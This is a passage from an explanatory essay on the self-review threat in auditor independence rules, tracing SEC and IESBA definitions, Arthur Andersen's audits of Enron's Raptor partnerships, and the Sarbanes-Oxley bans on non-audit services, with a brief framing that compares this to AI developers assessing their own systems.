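# The Self-Review Threat in Auditor Independence Rules, and Its Use as a Model for Assessing AI

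## What an audit is and what the self-review threat means

In an audit, an outside accounting firm examines a company's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning errors or fraud large enough to matter to someone who relies on the figures. The opinion is worth little unless the firm is independent of the company, and a firm can lose its independence by doing part of the work it then examines. Accountants call this risk the self-review threat. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, the US Congress barred auditors of public companies from much of the work that creates this threat, and an international ethics code contains similar bans. Much the same problem arises when people who helped build an AI system also judge whether it is safe.

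### Who does what

A company's managers keep its records, choose its accounting policies, make estimates (such as how many customers will never pay) and prepare its financial statements. The audit firm then sends a team to test a selection of the figures, using tests called audit procedures. Investors read the auditor's opinion because they cannot check the books themselves. US securities law requires public companies to file financial statements that an independent accountant has audited. This requirement makes auditors "gatekeepers" to the securities markets, according to *Revision of the Commission's Auditor Independence Requirements*, a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, adopted in 2000.

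At many US-listed companies, the auditor also tests internal control over financial reporting, the company's checks meant to keep its accounts accurate. In May 2026, the SEC proposed exempting most listed companies from having to hire an outside auditor for this testing, though they would still have to maintain the controls and tell investors how well they work (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Proposes Scaling Back Auditor Testing of Fraud Safeguards*, 2026).

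The company pays for the audit, so the auditor's customer is the organisation under examination. Opponents of the SEC's 2000 rule argued that Congress must have accepted conflicts of interest of this kind, because it could have created a corps of government auditors and chose not to. The SEC answered that this argument "proves too much", because it would make the legal requirement of independence meaningless. Congress had tolerated the one conflict that arises whenever a client pays a private auditor, but it did not follow that Congress approved of every further conflict.

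The audit committee, a group of the company's directors, partly addresses the payment problem by hiring and overseeing the auditor and approving the auditor's other work. The SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence*, which put the post-Enron statute into effect in 2003, says the committee has a "unique ability" to insulate the auditor from management pressure.

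The self-review threat comes from that "other work". Accounting firms also sell tax advice, valuations, software projects and other services, and when a firm does such work for a company it audits, the work is called a non-audit service. The international code uses the term "non-assurance service", which is slightly narrower because accountants can give assurance on things other than accounts. The same work for a company the firm does not audit creates no self-review threat, and the SEC's rules do not restrict it.

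Auditors of "public interest entities", which include listed companies, banks, insurers and similar bodies, face stricter rules than other auditors. *Revisions to the Non-Assurance Services Provisions of the Code* (2021), from the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), sets this stricter standard on the ground that people with a stake in such companies expect more independence. More than 130 jurisdictions adopt, adapt or refer to IESBA's code.

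### Independence in fact and in appearance

Auditors must be independent both in their actual state of mind, with nothing improper influencing their judgment, and in how their situation would appear to an outsider. The code of the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales, ICAEW (2026), closely follows IESBA's text and requires auditors to avoid circumstances so significant that a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that their objectivity was compromised. For the SEC, the outsider is a reasonable investor who knows all the relevant facts.

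Some commenters on the 2000 rule wanted the SEC to drop appearance and require only independence in fact, arguing that nobody can say precisely what a reasonable investor would think. The SEC replied that a test of fact alone would be even less precise, because without a confession or "some way of recording the auditor's thoughts", a regulator can only infer the auditor's state of mind from circumstances. The SEC also cited the Supreme Court to argue that accurate accounts are not enough if the public does not believe they are accurate. Investors who see the auditor as the company's advocate will get nothing from the audit opinion, even if it is honest.

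A firm can therefore break the independence rules without making a biased judgment. The regulator only has to show that the relationship existed, not that any figure was wrong.

### The definition and its parts

For audits, IESBA defines the self-review threat as the risk that a firm will not appropriately evaluate an earlier judgment or activity by someone in the firm or its network. A network is a group of linked firms, such as the national firms that trade under one international name. The definition covers earlier work that was part of a non-assurance service and that the audit team will now rely on. An invented case helps to show each of the definition's conditions separately.

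Suppose a small manufacturer pays an accounting firm to keep its books. In March, a bookkeeper at the firm records a $200,000 furnace repair as a purchase of new equipment. The full cost of a repair counts against that year's profit, whereas the cost of equipment is spread over its useful life. If that life is ten years, only $20,000 counts against this year's profit, so the reported profit is $180,000 too high. The following January, a different employee of the same firm begins auditing the accounts.

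A self-review threat requires an earlier judgment or activity. Deciding that the furnace bill was equipment is a judgment. Copying invoices into a ledger takes hardly any judgment, but the definition covers it because it is an activity. The definition also covers installing the software that produces the ledger. The SEC pointed out in 2003 that if the system produces wrong figures, the accountant who designed or installed it has to report on their own firm's work.

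A self-review threat arises only when the work being audited came from the audit firm itself. The bookkeeper and the auditor need not be the same person or have met. If a bookkeeper with no connection to the firm made the mistaken entry, the auditor might still miss it, but that would be an ordinary audit failure. Under the 2003 rule, an audit firm may use its own valuation specialists to check a figure produced by the client, or by an outside specialist working for the client, but it may not supply the figure. The firm would use the same expertise in both cases, perhaps on the same asset, so the rule depends entirely on who produced the figure.

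The audit team has to rely on the earlier work because the furnace entry directly affects the equipment total and the profit figure, and the team will form a view on both. If the firm had also advised the manufacturer on the layout of its warehouse, nothing in the audit would depend on that advice. The SEC applied the same reasoning to computer systems in 2000, when it saw no significant reason to worry about an audit firm's work on hardware or software unrelated to the client's accounts.

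The warehouse fee could still threaten the auditor's independence in another way, which is why the code treats self-review as one of five threats. A self-interest threat is the risk that money or some other stake, such as shares in the client, will sway the auditor's judgment. An advocacy threat is the risk that the auditor will lose objectivity by promoting the client's position, for example in a dispute with a third party. A familiarity threat is the risk that a long or close relationship will leave the auditor too sympathetic to the client or too ready to accept its work. An intimidation threat is the risk that real or perceived pressure, such as a threat of dismissal over a disagreement, will deter the auditor from acting objectively. ICAEW notes that one arrangement can create more than one of these threats. In the bookkeeping job, for example, the firm is checking its own entries and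 also has a fee to protect.

### The SEC's principles

American rules start from a shorter list of principles. As the SEC put it in 2003, an auditor cannot function in the role of management, audit his or her own work, or serve as the client's advocate. The bans on particular services largely derive from these principles. Keeping a client's books, for example, violates the first two, because bookkeeping is management's job and the auditor would later have to examine the books.

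The rule's text also covers mutual or conflicting interests between auditor and client. In 2000, the SEC gave the example of an auditor who values a business by projecting its future cash flows, and who may then come to share the client's interest in seeing the forecast come true. This concern is different from self-review, although the same valuation raises both.

The SEC first proposed to write these four considerations into the general standard of independence. Some commenters found them too general to apply, and the SEC moved them to a preliminary note, where they serve only as guidance on relationships and services that the specific prohibitions do not mention. They partly match IESBA's five threats. Auditing one's own work corresponds to the self-review threat, and acting as an advocate corresponds to the advocacy threat, but IESBA covers taking on management responsibilities in a separate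 requirement outside the five threats.

The SEC is reviewing its independence rules. Ho (2026), in *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening Auditor Independence Rules*, reports that the agency's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, denied any plan to weaken them. Hohl's reasons for the review include private equity investment in accounting firms and the spread of AI among companies and their auditors. Large companies also complain that the restrictions leave them with no choice of auditor. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Conversation with SEC Leaders* (2026), the staff will first update its published answers to common questions. It will then work with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms under the SEC's supervision, to modernise the board's standards and align them with the SEC's. The SEC might then revisit its own rules, with no proposal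 before 2027.

### Not seeing an error and not reporting it

The furnace case suggests two different reasons why a firm may be bad at checking its own work. The auditor may look at the entry and see nothing wrong with it, because the firm trained both employees, the auditor finds the bookkeeper's reasoning persuasive, and a colleague's entry does not invite suspicion. Or the auditor may spot the mistake at once but be reluctant to report it, because somebody would have to tell the client that the firm it pays to keep its books got them wrong by $180,000.

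The SEC's 2003 argument against auditors doing bookkeeping for clients relies largely on the second answer. The SEC first doubts that an accountant could stay objective about the firm's own bookkeeping, or that a reasonable investor would believe it. But the only mechanism it describes begins after the accountant has found an error. The accountant could then be under pressure not to raise it, because the firm could lose its bookkeeping contract or face a greater risk of litigation. Similarly, the SEC says investors may think an accountant "unwilling to challenge" a computer system that he or she installed. Inability comes up in the discussion of valuations, where the SEC says only that "some" believe an accountant who prepared a projection "may be unable to evaluate skeptically" the result.

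Three years earlier, the SEC had given more weight to the risk that auditors would fail to see their own errors. It thought it was too much to expect an auditor who kept a client's books to review the same records with an "objective eye," and that an auditor who appraised an asset at mid-year was "less likely to question his or her own work" at year-end. But it also raised incentives, saying that auditors would find it hard to stay objective about their firm's own bookkeeping, especially where finding an error would cast doubt on the service the firm had provided.

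The international code classifies these cases as different threats. In ICAEW's list of examples, having prepared the original data behind the records under examination is a self-review threat, while discovering a significant error in a colleague's earlier work is a self-interest threat. By that classification, the SEC's most explicit argument against bookkeeping in 2003 concerns self-interest, although the SEC was defending the principle that nobody should audit their own work. The code also supports the other argument, since it warns accountants about confirmation bias (giving more weight to evidence that fits what one already believes) and about anchoring on an initial piece of information, both of which can occur without a contract or a lawsuit.

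The two answers probably overlap in practice. Academics who testified before the 2000 rule was adopted presented research suggesting that a stake in the outcome skews a person's perception without their noticing. An auditor whose firm stands to lose a contract may therefore find the furnace entry convincing and never have to decide whether to keep quiet.

Still, the distinction matters for the choice of remedy. If the problem is that people miss their own mistakes, a reviewer from another department may be enough, and ICAEW does list a reviewer from outside the team as a possible safeguard against self-review. But that reviewer works for the same firm, which would lose the same contract and face the same lawsuit. ICAEW also lists having a different firm redo part of the work as a possible safeguard against both self-interest and self-review. Self-interest also better explains why a rule would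 cover whole firms. An auditor who never met the bookkeeper has no personal attachment to the furnace entry, and if attachment to one's own work were the entire problem, barring individuals from auditing their own entries would go a long way toward solving it. The fee and the liability belong to the firm, whichever employee does the checking. Only experiments can settle whether people also go easy on a colleague's work when no money is at stake.

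## How Enron and Arthur Andersen led to a legal ban

### The SEC's first attempt

In June 2000, eighteen months before Enron went bankrupt, the SEC proposed a list of services that auditors could not sell to their audit clients. Much of the list repeated bans that already existed in some form. According to *The Push for Auditor Independence* (Palmrose and Saul, 2001), the two additions that mattered most to the firms were designing a client's financial information systems and running its internal audit, the function that tests a company's own controls. The proposal would also have required companies to publish what they paid their auditors for each service.

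Consulting and similar services earned the five largest accounting firms more than $15 billion in the United States in 1999, according to the SEC. This was about half of their revenue, up from 13% in 1981. Opponents of the proposal pointed out that most of this money came from companies the firms did not audit. Consulting for audit clients brought in only 10% of revenue, and almost three-quarters of those clients bought none. The SEC replied that the share of audit clients paying more for consulting than for the audit had more than tripled in two years, to 4.6%. Witnesses also told the SEC that firms sold audits at a loss for a chance at the consulting work. *Make Audits Pay*, a guide from the profession's institute, taught auditors to become "business advisers" and described such an adviser as an advocate for the client.

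Much of the dispute was about evidence. Zoe-Vonna Palmrose, who held a chair of auditing named after the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), and Ralph Saul, a retired insurance executive and former SEC official, had both served on a panel that examined a large sample of audits. The panel found no case in which other work for the client had impaired the audit, and found that in about a quarter of the engagements where the auditor did such work, it had made the audit more effective. Palmrose and Saul also thought a "reasonable investor" could not judge why a company had bought a service from its auditor, and that the audit committee should decide because it knew the facts.

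The SEC replied that demanding proof that lost independence causes failed audits was like demanding proof that every breach of a fire code causes a catastrophic fire. Lawyers who sued audit firms had testified that confidentiality orders kept the relevant documents from the public. The Manhattan district attorney, Robert Morgenthau, said that in most of his cases it was impossible to tell whether money had influenced the auditor's opinion. These obstacles would make direct evidence scarce if the harm were real, but it would be just as scarce if there were no harm. The SEC accepted that it was judging probabilities and said its rules had to be preventive, whereas the head of one accounting firm had suggested waiting for "a train wreck or a stockmarket crash" before restricting the firms.

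Opponents also argued that the fear of lawsuits and lost reputation kept auditors honest. John Coffee, a law professor, testified that Congress and the Supreme Court had greatly reduced the threat of lawsuits since 1994, for example by ending private suits against accountants for aiding a fraud. On reputation, the SEC cited studies suggesting that incentives differ within a firm, because the partner in charge and the local office keep much of the income from a client while the whole firm shares the damage if an audit fails.

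The firms and their allies threatened to sue and looked for support in Congress, and the SEC weakened its proposal. The final rule of November 2000 dropped expert services from the list and restricted valuations only where the result was likely to be material to the accounts or the auditor would have to audit it. Firms could still design financial systems for audit clients if the client's management took responsibility for them and the company disclosed the fees. They could also do up to 40% of a client's internal audit work, measured in hours. This cap did not apply to clients with less than $200 million in assets, or to internal audits of operations unrelated to the accounts. The SEC decided against banning all non-audit services. It also rejected a rule requiring only disclosure, because telling investors that an auditor lacks independence does not restore it. Firms had until August 2002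 to comply with the limits on valuations and internal audit.

### What Enron paid Andersen

Enron was a Houston company that traded energy and invested in other companies. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms. In its 2001 proxy statement, the first under the new disclosure rule, Enron reported paying Andersen $25 million for the 2000 audit and $27 million for other services. The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says*, a report on a December 2001 congressional hearing, put the year's total at $47.5 million.

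Part of Enron's $27 million paid for work other than consulting that the SEC itself did not consider a problem. The rule required companies to put tax work, audits of pension plans and checks on share-offering documents into the same category as consulting, a general flaw that Palmrose and Saul complained about.

Andersen had also taken over Enron's internal audit in the 1990s and hired many of Enron's internal auditors. Kenneth Lay, Enron's chairman, wrote to the SEC in September 2000 to praise this "integrated" arrangement and ask the agency not to interfere. Andersen tested Enron's controls for management and then, as outside auditor, decided how far it could rely on those same controls.

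### The restatement

On 16 October 2001, Enron announced a $544 million charge against its earnings and a $1.2 billion cut in shareholders' equity, the value left for the owners after debts. Both came from dealings with a partnership that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran and partly owned. Three weeks later the company said it would correct its accounts back to 1997 because of errors involving two other partnerships. It filed for bankruptcy on 2 December. At a later hearing, the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee put the losses at more than 4,000 jobs and $70 billion in wealth.

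Enron's board appointed a committee of three directors to investigate the partnerships. Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002), in *Report of Investigation*, usually called the Powers Report, set out the corrections, in millions of dollars:

| Year | Net income first reported | Cut in net income | Cut in shareholders' equity | Increase in debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 105 | 28 | 258 | 711 |
| 1998 | 703 | 133 | 391 | 561 |
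| 1999 | 893 | 248 | 710 | 685 |
| 2000 | 979 | 99 | 754 | 628 |

Over the four years, the restatement removed $508 million of net income, or about a fifth of what Enron had reported. According to Enron's records, Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on the partnerships, on top of its regular audit fees.

CNNMoney's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quoted Andersen's C.E. Andrews, who called the report "nothing more than a self-review". He had a point, because Enron's directors were investigating their own company, and one of the three, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the board's finance committee when it approved some of the deals. His two colleagues, who had joined the board only after the October announcement, therefore took sole responsibility for the passages about the board. The investigators got accounting advice from Deloitte & Touche, a competitor of Andersen. They could not compel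 anyone to testify, and Andersen showed them only some of its working papers. The figures for fees and corrections are more reliable than the judgments about motive, because they come from Enron's own records and public filings.

### One structure, step by step

The partnerships worked through special purpose entities, companies set up for a single deal. Enron could leave an entity out of its own accounts if an independent owner controlled it, put in at least 3% of the entity's assets, and kept that money at risk throughout. Andersen came to audit its own advice on one of these entities, Talon, which was the core of a scheme called Raptor I.

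Enron held stakes in other companies and recorded every change in their value in its quarterly profit. By late 1999 the stakes had risen steeply, and Enron wanted protection in case they fell. A company normally gets this protection by buying a hedge, in which an outside counterparty promises to cover the loss in return for a fee. Enron's stakes were too large and too hard to sell for an ordinary hedge, so it created its own counterparty.

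Enron set up Talon, the first of four vehicles called the Raptors, in April 2000. LJM2, Fastow's partnership, put in $30 million in cash to meet the 3% test. Enron put in its own shares, and rights to more shares, with a market value of about $537 million. Talon had promised not to sell or hedge the shares for three years, so the parties valued them at about 35% below the market price, and Enron counted the $187 million difference as a cushion against losses. PwC, which did not audit Enron, supplied the opinion supporting the discount, so Andersen was not reviewing its own valuation. But Powers and colleagues found that Andersen's accountants were "closely involved" in structuring the Raptors and billed about $335,000 for work on creating them.

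On 1 May 2000, Enron's managers presented the scheme to the board's finance committee. They listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk and cited Andersen's review as part of their response to it. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, said Andersen had spent considerable time on the structure and was comfortable with it. The same day, according to exhibits from a 2002 U.S. Senate hearing, Andersen briefed Enron's audit committee on the riskiest areas of the company's financial reporting and gave it a summary of Andersen's fees.

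Before Talon hedged anything, LJM2 had to get its money back with a profit. Enron paid Talon $41 million for the right to sell Enron shares to Talon at a fixed price, which amounted to a bet against Enron's own stock. Talon then passed $41 million on to LJM2. This payment was recorded in the accounts as a profit on LJM2's investment, so the original $30 million still counted as money at risk, although LJM2 had already received more than that in cash. Fastow later told LJM2's investors that their return did not depend on how the hedges turned out.

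Talon then promised to cover any fall in stakes with a nominal value of about $734 million. When the stakes lost value, Enron recorded the amount Talon owed it as a gain, which cancelled the loss. Since Talon had little to pay with except Enron's shares, Enron was insuring itself. A handwritten note on the finance committee's papers for 1 May reads, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." The parties agreed most of these contracts in mid-September but dated them 3 August. Andersen had asked Enron to repeat the 3% test for every new contract, but with a single date Enron had to do the test only once. One of the stakes had also reached its highest price ever on 3 August, so using that date allowed Enron to offset nearly $75 million of later losses.

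By mid-December, Talon's debts exceeded its assets. Enron would normally have had to record a loss for the part of the debt that Talon could not pay. Instead, Enron's accountants, working with Andersen, had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days. That period included the end of the year, and the 2000 accounts showed no such loss.

Early in 2001, Andersen audited those accounts. It had to decide whether Talon was really a separate entity and whether Enron could count on the money Talon owed. Andersen had advised on the first question the previous spring and on the second in December, so objecting would have meant telling Enron that the firm's earlier advice was wrong. Enron's profit also depended on that advice. It reported pre-tax earnings of $286 million for the last quarter of 2000, but would have reported a loss of $176 million without the Raptors.

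The scheme lasted nine more months. A further restructuring in March 2001 let Enron avoid a $504 million charge. In August, accountants at Enron and Andersen discovered a basic mistake. Talon had given Enron a $172 million IOU for Enron shares, and Enron had counted the IOU as an increase in shareholders' equity. A promise to pay for shares doesn't increase equity until the money is paid. Enron had made the same kind of entry for another $828 million in March. Enron's accountants said Andersen had approved the March entries, but Andersen apparently disputed this. Enron closed the Raptors in September, and they were the source of both the charge and the equity cut that it announced in October. Andersen had billed about $1.3 million for all its work on the Raptors.

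### Self-review, fees and other failings

The Raptors are the clearest case of self-review at Enron. Andersen advised on the structures throughout, and Powers and colleagues found no discussion of several important accounting problems in the working papers they saw. The $1 billion equity error in particular looks like a mistake that nobody noticed. Andersen insisted on correcting it once it was discovered, though by then Enron's share price had fallen far and its chief executive had resigned.

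An earlier hedge, made in 1999 through the partnership LJM1, fits the same pattern. Andersen concluded that the entity passed the 3% test, and presumably told Enron so. Joseph Berardino, Andersen's chief executive, admitted to Congress in December 2001 that this conclusion was wrong. The error went uncorrected through two annual audits and accounts for $103 million of the $508 million that Enron took off its net income.

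The other $405 million came from Chewco, where the evidence of self-review is thin. In 1997, Enron used Chewco, an entity run by one of Fastow's subordinates, as the independent partner it needed to keep an investment fund and its debts off its balance sheet. Nearly all of Chewco's supposed outside capital was borrowed from Barclays, and $6.6 million of it failed the test because cash collateral protected the bank from loss. Andersen billed $80,000 for reviewing the deal. Berardino testified that his firm had performed audit procedures on it and never learned of the collateral. The committee could neither confirm nor refute this, though it saw papers showing that Andersen had traced the larger payment from which the collateral came. If Berardino was right, Andersen missed the flaw behind about four-fifths of the restated income because Enron's people concealed it, which can also happen to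 an auditor that sells no other services.

Fee dependence is easier to infer than to prove. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. An e-mail about the meeting, which congressional investigators later released, recorded doubts about Enron's disclosures and noted that fees from Enron might reach $100 million a year. A week later, the partner in charge told Enron's audit committee that Andersen had reviewed the required disclosures for adequacy and would give the accounts a clean opinion. Because the partners could see the problem, this looks more like the self-interest threat than the self-review threat. But the fees at stake came from the whole relationship, including the audit. Andersen's advice on the partnerships brought in $5.7 million over about five years, roughly a tenth of what Enron paid the firm in 2000 alone.

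Other failures had less to do with either threat. Andersen had a group of technical experts who were supposed to check difficult questions for the teams serving clients. Carl Bass, a member of this group, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and the Houston team overruled him. Andersen removed him from Enron matters in March 2001 after Enron complained about him. ICAEW lists review by someone outside the team as a possible safeguard, and Bass did spot problems, but the team could ignore him. The team may also have ignored advice on the 45-day guarantee. An Andersen memo of December 2000 records that the team consulted two partners in Chicago. An amended version, dated October 2001, adds that those partners had said the guarantee was not a permissible way to avoid the loss. Either the team went ahead against their advice, or someone changed the record after the trouble began. Fear of losing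 a large client may explain why the team prevailed over Bass, but it had the power to overrule him because of how Andersen was organised.

In October 2001, after the SEC had started asking Enron about the partnerships, Andersen's Houston staff destroyed large numbers of Enron documents. They stopped only after the SEC subpoenaed the firm in November. The staff were trying to escape the consequences of the audits, and the shredding does not explain why the audits had failed.

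### Whether non-audit work was to blame

Andersen always denied that its non-audit work had compromised the audit. In a statement published by Accountancy Age (*Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002*, 2002), it admitted one error of judgment, said Enron had withheld information about another partnership, and called its audits rigorous. Writing before the Powers Report appeared, Palmrose and Saul saw no clear evidence that non-audit services had impaired the Enron audit.

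Non-audit work made up about 52% of what Enron paid Andersen in 2000, which was not unusual. The median share was 61% among companies studied by a corporate governance research group, according to Sustainability Reports' *IRRC Finds Companies Pay High Proportion of Non-Audit Related Fees to Auditors*. Marriott paid Andersen $31 million that year, 97% of it for non-audit services. These figures are a fair argument against blaming the fee mix, because if a high share of such fees ruined audits, worse scandals should have turned up elsewhere first. They don't rule out a self-review problem, since a firm can advise on one disastrous structure for a small fee.

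Andersen's advice on the partnerships may not have been a separate service from the audit, since auditors routinely discuss with clients how to account for a deal before it closes. CNNMoney (2002) reported that Berardino described the $5.7 million as payment for reviewing the entities, whereas the Powers committee called it advice beyond the regular audit. Nothing on the SEC's June 2000 list plainly covered this work. Even if the SEC had adopted the whole list, Andersen could probably have kept advising on the Raptors, unless the SEC had relied on the general principle that auditors must not audit their own work.

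Defenders of a ban can reply that the same principle justified the list, and that Enron showed what happens when a firm ignores it. The fees also support their case more than the critics allow. The $25 million for the audit was unavoidable, but the other $27 million was not, and it roughly doubled what Andersen stood to lose by upsetting its client. This does not prove that Andersen would have stood up to Enron if it had sold only audits. The Raptors are good evidence that self-review can do serious harm, but much weaker evidence for banning the particular services on the SEC's list. The case for banning those services still rested mainly on the SEC's preventive argument of 2000.

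### The end of Andersen and the passage of the Act

In March 2002, the Justice Department announced an indictment of Andersen as a firm for obstructing justice by destroying the documents. Clients were already leaving, and many more left before the trial. A Houston jury convicted the firm on 15 June. The SEC does not let convicted felons audit public companies, and Andersen gave up that work by the end of August.

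On 31 May 2005, the Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction. The trial judge's instructions had allowed jurors to convict the firm without finding that it knew it was doing wrong, or that it had a particular official proceeding in mind when it told staff to follow its policy on discarding documents. The Court had no reason to consider whether the Enron audits were sound. The ruling came too late to save the firm, which had shrunk from about 28,000 US employees to a few hundred.

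Congress had meanwhile taken up the audit rules. The House passed a bill in April 2002, and the Senate Banking Committee produced a stricter one. On 20 June, the SEC proposed its own plan for a new board to oversee auditors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enron*. Five days later, WorldCom, a telephone company that Andersen had also audited, disclosed that it had recorded $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as investments, much as the bookkeeper in the invented example recorded a furnace repair as equipment.

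Opposition to a strict bill collapsed, and on 25 July 2002 the House approved the final text by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on 30 July. The Act put most of the SEC's original list into law, including the bans on internal audit and financial systems work that the firms had defeated in 2000. The 40% cap on internal audit, which the SEC had delayed to give the firms time to adjust, took effect six days after the signing.

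## What American law stops auditors from doing for their clients

Section 201 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars an accounting firm from auditing a public company while selling it certain other services. In practice, the ban covers nine categories of service. Read literally, the text in the U.S. Code covers "any non-audit service" and gives the nine as examples, but a firm may provide a service outside them, such as tax advice, if the client's audit committee approves it in advance.

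The ban also covers work done before a firm becomes the auditor. Under Rule 2-01(c)(4), which sets out the banned services (SEC, 2021), a firm is not independent if it provides one of them at any point in the period that the accounts cover or while it is the company's auditor. A firm that keeps a company's books from January to March and becomes its auditor in June therefore cannot audit that year's accounts. Stopping the work does not make the firm independent for that period. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* (2017), a set of staff answers to common questions, describes a firm that did banned work in one year and none in the next. The firm may audit the second year's accounts, but if the first year's accounts later need correcting, it may not audit the corrected version, because there is "not a cure for prohibited services".

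Amendments that took effect in June 2021 relaxed these rules in two situations. If an audit client merges with a company for which the firm was doing work that is banned for audit clients, the firm keeps its independence as long as it complied with the rules that applied before the merger, deals with the problem promptly and has controls for spotting such cases. When a company files with the SEC for the first time, the agency looks back only to the start of the last financial year before the filing, provided the firm met the independence standards that applied to it in earlier years.

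### The nine categories

The SEC explained the categories in 2003, mostly by reference to its three principles: an auditor must not act as management, audit its own work or serve as the client's advocate.

| Category in section 201 | Main objection | Exception if the firm will not audit the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and preparing financial statements | Own work; management | Yes |
| Designing and installing financial information systems | Own work; management | Yes |
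| Valuations, fairness opinions and contribution-in-kind reports | Own work; for fairness opinions, also management | Yes |
| Actuarial services | Own work; management | Yes |
| Internal audit | Own work; management | Yes |
| Management functions and human resources | Management; a stake in the success of people the firm helped to hire | No |
| Broker, dealer, investment adviser and investment banking services | Advocacy; own work; a stake in the value of investments | No |
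| Legal services, and expert services unrelated to the audit | Advocacy | No |
| Any other service that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) bans by regulation | Depends on the service | Depends on the regulation |

A fairness opinion is a view on whether the price in a deal is adequate. In a contribution-in-kind report, a firm gives a similar view when an investor pays for shares with property instead of cash. Actuaries estimate long-run obligations such as pensions and insurance claims.

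Self-review also occurs outside the first five categories. A firm that advises a client on its investments has an interest in how they perform, and must later judge whether the client's managers valued them properly. A firm that helped choose a client's finance director may be reluctant to report that the director is performing badly, because that would mean admitting its own recommendation was poor. These other categories have no exception for unaudited results, presumably because the harm does not depend on whether the auditor checks a particular figure.

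The SEC objected to legal and expert services because the firm would be taking the client's side. An auditor may not help a client's lawyers defend the client against an SEC investigation. But the audit committee may hire the same auditor to investigate a suspected irregularity, for example in a subsidiary's stock records, because the auditor is then finding facts rather than arguing a case. If a lawsuit follows, the auditor may testify about what it found.

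The last category lets the PCAOB add to the list, though the board probably won't do so soon. Bloomberg Law's *Auditor Ethics Guidance Ready for a Refresh, SEC Official Says* (2026) reports that the SEC's chief accountant, Kurt Hohl, told a conference in May that the SEC is responsible for independence rules and that the PCAOB does not "need their own rules".

### Whether the firm will audit the result

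A firm may do work in the first five categories only if "it is reasonable to conclude" that its auditors will not apply audit procedures to the results. This is a legal test for the self-review threat. The firm in the furnace case could not have met it, because an audit has to cover the figures that the firm's bookkeeping produced.

The SEC had first proposed a weaker test for bookkeeping, valuation and actuarial work. It would have barred the service only "where it is reasonably likely" that the firm would audit the results. The difference matters when nobody can tell in advance. Suppose a firm's actuaries estimate what a client will owe for its retired employees' healthcare, and it is unclear whether the audit team will need to examine the figure. Under the proposal, the firm could have done the work unless an audit of the figure was likely. Under the final rule, the firm has to turn the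 work down unless it has good reason to expect that no audit of the figure will take place. The SEC said it changed the wording to narrow the circumstances in which firms could use the exception. (Its account of the proposal is not consistent. In the passage on bookkeeping, it describes the proposed ban as already applying "unless" an audit was unlikely, which would make the change much smaller.)

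The proposal had no exception for systems design or internal audit. Some commenters asked for an internal audit exception, and the SEC used the same wording in all five categories for consistency. The change therefore tightened three of the proposed bans and loosened these two.

Firms then asked whether they could keep the books of a client's subsidiary that was too small to matter to the group's accounts, on the ground that nobody would audit those books. The SEC staff rejected this argument. Deciding that a subsidiary is too small to matter is an audit judgment, and the work behind that judgment is an audit procedure, so the books are subject to audit procedures even if the audit team examines them no further. The reasoning is a little circular, but it stops firms from using their own view of what is material to justify selling a service.

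The exception does apply when the results go into accounts that the firm doesn't audit. A firm that audits a company's employee benefit plan, but not the company, may do valuations or bookkeeping for the company if the work doesn't affect the plan's accounts or its audit. When a private equity group owns two companies that run their finances and operations separately, a firm may be able to audit one and keep the books of the other. In an ordinary corporate group, shared managers, shared systems or dealings between the companies could rule this out. Since June 2021, the SEC has treated companies with a common owner as part of the same audit client only if both are material to the owner. Materiality can therefore affect which companies count as clients, but a firm can't use it to justify providing a banned service to a client.

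### Computer systems

An auditor may not design a client's enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which runs much of a company's business, such as purchasing, stock and payroll, from shared data. The SEC gave this example in 2003, explaining that the client's financial reports would be based on the system. Some commenters asked for a dollar threshold, but the SEC instead barred work on systems that produce information "reasonably likely" to be material. Nobody can settle what is material until the accounts are nearly finished, so the audit firm and the client have to go by the general nature of the information.

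Even a small add-on to permitted software can fall under the ban. Some accounting firms sell software that prepares tax returns, and the SEC staff let audit clients buy it with the audit committee's approval. Some also sell a module that uses the same data to calculate the tax charge for the financial statements. An auditor may not sell this module to a client because, the staff reasoned, it generates a significant part of the accounts, even if the client's employees type in its results by hand.

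An auditor may still recommend improvements to a client's system, and may assess its controls while someone else is building it. In the SEC's example, a company hires an outside contractor to design an inventory system, and the auditor may recommend controls when the contractor asks. Auditing standards already require auditors to understand and test a client's controls, so it would be odd to forbid them to mention a weakness they had found. The SEC also argued that designing a control involves making decisions for the client, whereas recommending one leaves the decision to management.

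This reasoning fits the ban on acting as management better than the ban on auditing one's own work. If the contractor adopts the auditor's recommendation word for word, the auditor will later test a control it devised. Management formally made the decision, but the auditor may be as reluctant to conclude that the control was a bad idea as if it had made the decision itself. The SEC accepted this risk because better controls improve a company's reporting and make a good audit easier. A total ban on advice would also have kept useful information from the people who could act on it.

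### Internal audit

An outside auditor that also does a client's internal audit, as Andersen did at Enron, ends up relying on its own firm's work. The SEC noted that a firm in this position becomes part of the control system it is supposed to evaluate. The firm also takes over a responsibility that belongs to management.

The ban replaced the 40% cap set in 2000 and ended the exemption for smaller companies. Some commenters wanted to keep the exemption because the change would be disproportionately expensive for those companies. The auditor may still perform internal audits unrelated to the accounts, such as checking whether factories follow safety procedures. It may also do one-off jobs for which management takes responsibility, as long as they do not add up to running the internal audit. For example, it could test controls that management had picked and report the results.

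### A valuation, worked through

Companies must value many things that have no market price, including unfinished research and much of what they acquire in a merger. In 2003 the SEC objected that an auditor that supplied such a value would probably have to review its own "key assumptions or variables" at the end of the year. The value can depend heavily on just one of them.

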